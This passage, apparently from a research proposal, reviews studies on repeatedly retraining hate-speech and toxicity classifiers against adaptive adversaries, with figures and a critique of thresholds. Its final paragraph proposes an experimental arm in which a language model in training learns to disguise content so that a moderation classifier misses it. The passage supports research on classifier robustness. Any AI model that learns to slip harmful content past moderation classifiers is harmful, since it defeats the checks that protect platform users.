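### Does retraining keep pace?

Retraining can make a classifier much harder to fool, but existing studies do not show that it keeps up with people or models that continue to adapt. In *Learning from the Worst*, an early test of repeated retraining, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) started with a hate speech classifier trained on 11 existing datasets and asked trained annotators to write entries it would misjudge. They retrained it on those entries and repeated the process, collecting 41,255 entries over four rounds.

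The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. It barely fell in the last round, which may reflect the annotators' growing skill as much as a limit to retraining. In that round, 44.5% of implicitly hostile entries still fooled the classifier, compared with 18.3% of threats. People also found the later entries harder to judge. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, so the labels available for retraining became less reliable as the hate became subtler.

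The classifier's accuracy also rose from 60% to 95% on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases. After the first retraining, it recognised 91% of the hateful cases but wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless ones. Later rounds corrected this. The test was not fully independent, because some of the annotators' instructions targeted weaknesses that HateCheck also covers. Vidgen and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially on entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data. A classifier that has adapted to one group's ways of disguising hate may therefore be worse at detecting another's.

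More recently, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied when to retrain a classifier and on which posts. In *DriftGuard*, they monitored a small toxicity classifier for several signs of change, including more uncertain scores and more missed harm. In both of their tests, the classifier was missing more toxic posts, but a general measure of change in the text did not reach its alarm threshold. They then updated the classifier with 800 examples, chosen mainly because it was likely to misclassify them.

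| Test data | Toxic posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments from Civil Comments, before update | 85% | 22% |
| The same, after update | 88% | 21% |
| Hate speech collected by Vidgen and colleagues, before update | 71% | 63% |
| The same, after update | 85% | 71% |

Xin and colleagues do not report the false-positive rates in the last column, but these follow from their accuracy and missed-harm figures. On the Civil Comments data, the updated classifier caught slightly more harm without flagging more harmless posts. On the harder data, it caught much more harm, but the classifier flagged most harmless posts both before and after the update.

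Some of that gain may have come from the threshold rather than from learning. Xin and colleagues set the original classifier's threshold on its old data and the updated classifier's threshold on the new data. Lowering the original's threshold would also have caught more harm and flagged more harmless posts, so a fair test would set both thresholds on the new data. They also compared their method with an update on random examples. That comparison is unreliable because the published figures for the random update imply a different share of toxic posts in what should be the same test set.

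Neither study measures how long a live platform takes to retrain its classifier on a new disguise. Someone first has to notice the disguise, collect examples and label them. If a disguise stays popular for six weeks and this work takes four, the updated classifier can catch it only in the last two. Xin and colleagues had correct labels from the start, and note that a live system may have to rely on delayed reviews or weaker signals.

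A language model in training could adapt faster than people do, because it can update after every batch of posts, but the classifier can be retrained only after people label more posts. The fourth arm could measure the effect of this delay by retraining the classifier after every round in some runs and after every fifth round in others. Unlike Vidgen and colleagues' annotators, the model in this arm would get no reward for disguised content that its readers ignored.
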